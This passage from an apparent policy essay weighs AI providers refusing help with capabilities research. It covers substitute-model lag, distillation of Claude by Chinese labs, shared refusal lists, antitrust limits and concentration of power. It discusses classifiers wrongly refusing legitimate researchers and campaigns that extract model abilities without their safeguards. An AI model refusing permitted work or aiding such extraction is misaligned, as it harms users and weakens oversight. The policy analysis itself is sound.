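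Anthropic's test of how far Claude can speed up a small training program gives a rough idea of how much a model can improve in a few months. If Claude's average speed-up grew at a steady rate between May 2025 and April 2026, it doubled roughly every 2.7 months. The next table shows what a substitute would have scored in April 2026 if it had improved at the same rate but trailed Claude by some months.

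| Months behind | Speed-up on the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 times |
| 3 | 24 times |
| 6 | 11 times |
| 9 | 5 times |

These scores probably exaggerate how much research a refused user would lose, because making code run faster is only one part of research. A substitute nine months behind would still speed code up slightly more than fourfold, and a fourfold speed-up takes a skilled person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures on longer tasks suggest a smaller loss. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents finished without human help doubled between March and October, so a substitute seven months behind on the same path would finish half as many.

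The lag also limits how long a gate can withhold a given level of help. If the best downloadable model is six months behind, a refused user can have today's best help in about six months. The user's tool will remain older than the provider's only if the provider keeps improving its own model. A refused user may not have to wait at all if another American company sells a model of similar quality and will help with the same work.

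Distillation can shorten the lag. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank report. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model using data from Claude Fable 5, which had been publicly available for only about ten weeks when they published the advisory. Two days later, Anthropic reported that the campaigns it had confirmed were aimed at its Opus models.

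Nobody has measured how much of the catching up is due to distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, but that outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese developers concentrated on what customers would pay for. A gate might therefore have little effect on the lag even if it stopped all distillation.

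### What providers would have to share

The leading providers could deal with substitutes by all refusing the same work, but they would first need a common definition of it. If every company adopted Anthropic's wording, help with "the development of competing AI models", the rule would oddly hurt university groups more than rival companies. OpenAI would lose Claude's help and Anthropic would lose GPT's, but each would still have a leading model of its own. A university group that trained models would lose help from both. RUSI describes access to frontier models in general as a set of improvised arrangements, with no agreement about who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, or how someone can challenge a decision.

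Providers would also need to compare what they know about customers. According to CNAS, a developer that spreads its requests over several services shows each one only a fragment of its activity, and legal and privacy constraints limit what American companies can tell each other. Cloud companies make this harder. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its service that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with Anthropic. The US agencies want companies to share more, and Anthropic already shares some findings with other AI companies after it shuts down an operation.

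Sharing a list of refused users would also spread mistakes. Suppose a safety researcher uses three providers, each with a 1% chance of wrongly refusing them. If the providers' errors are independent and they share nothing, the chance that all three refuse is one in a million. If each refuses anyone on the others' lists, the chance rises to about 3%. In practice, similar classifiers would misread the same project, so the risk without sharing would be higher than one in a million. But a shared list would still remove the researcher's easiest remedy, trying another provider. This has already happened to banking customers such as the retiree in Maryland.

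Congress could require some of this cooperation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April, would direct the government to identify and punish foreign "entities of concern" that extract capabilities from American models. OpenAI has also called for legislation, though its president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could help solve the distillation problem (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). The bill addresses who takes the capabilities and how, so it would not help a provider decide whether an American start-up's training script is capabilities research.

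### The antitrust problem

American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, but it is much stricter when competitors agree on whom to refuse. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include joint refusals to deal, or group boycotts. In a 1985 case about office-supply retailers, the Supreme Court held that, for many such refusals, courts should weigh the effects before condemning them. It treated boycotts more harshly when the companies had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete.

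An agreement among the leading AI companies not to help anyone build a competing model could fall into that harsher category, because they would be jointly denying new rivals a tool they all kept for themselves. Their lawyers could argue that a start-up can still hire engineers and use downloadable models, so it doesn't need Claude or GPT to compete. But the better those substitutes are, the less the agreement would slow new rivals, so the most effective agreement would also be the hardest to defend.

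A safety motive might not help AI companies much in defending a boycott under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a boycott by saying that more competitors would make AI less safe.

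Sharing evidence of fraud is easier to justify. In 1925 the Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them stop customers from obtaining extra cement by deception. Companies that exchange details of accounts opened with stolen cards are doing something fairly similar, provided each decides for itself how to respond. An agreement to refuse developers who honestly state their purpose is much further from that precedent.

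Providers could reduce the legal risk by letting an independent body define capabilities research, with published criteria and a right of appeal, and by leaving each provider free to adopt the definition. That would remove some of the certainty that made joint action attractive, because any provider could win customers by opting out. Congress could solve that problem by granting an exemption or making the rule compulsory, but the law would then have to define capabilities research itself.

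### Proposals for common limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work with OpenAI on such measurements, but argued that predicting text misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

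These limits would apply to the models companies build and leave open which customers a model may help. They would still partly replace a gate. If the leading companies kept their models below an agreed level, they would have less reason to worry about what customers did with them, and nobody would have to judge a customer's purpose. Competition law could be an obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

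Anthropic's own plan does affect outside users. In the same announcement as the 14-day wait, Dario Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During the pause, customers can use only existing models, whatever they want them for. If Anthropic's staff can meanwhile use newer ones, the pause will widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do.

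### Concentration of power or time for safeguards

A gate that restricts outsiders but not the provider has the same effect, which accumulates over time. If AI speeds up the provider's researchers by a factor of 1.5 and refused users by 1.4, as the simple model from earlier assumes, refused users would fall about 24 days further behind in a year. If all the providers joined the gate and no other useful model existed, refused users would work at their unaided speed and fall about four months further behind each year. Joint action would thus remove the substitutes that weaken a gate, but it would also concentrate the ability to do frontier research in the companies that joined.

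Governments can add to this concentration. According to RUSI, an AI company may gain a commercial advantage from being a trusted partner of the US government, and without common standards each company has to negotiate with officials alone. Countries that can't rely on access to American models may choose Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded family of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If countries make that choice, American companies would gain power over those who depend on their models but lose influence over everyone else.

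Supporters of gating can reply that even a few months' delay is valuable if people use it well. Developers who copy a model's abilities don't automatically copy its safeguards, so slower copying gives others more time to prepare. OpenAI trained one version of a small model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元. Protecting the reasoning could therefore slow the spread of hacking skills while software companies fix flaws.

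The argument is less straightforward for AI research. A software company that repairs a flaw is safer whether or not the attacker cooperates, but a method for making models more honest, found during a six-month delay, helps only if later developers use it. Some will, because honest models are also better products. Others may not, if they took the American model to avoid the expense of careful development.

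A provider could measure how long its gate delays access to comparable help by testing rival and downloadable models every month on the tasks its classifier flags. If these substitutes nearly match its best model within two months, the gate delays access by less than two months on those tasks. The provider could also publish how much its newest model speeds up its own researchers, so outsiders could see whether its lead was growing.

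It would take longer to find out whether anyone used the time well. Independent testers could check whether each new model from the developers the gate was meant to slow has better safeguards than earlier models of similar ability. If so, and if universities and careful competitors have not fallen much further behind, the benefits of the delay probably outweigh the harm from concentration. If the safeguards are no better and the provider's lead over everyone has grown, the gate has mainly made the provider more powerful.
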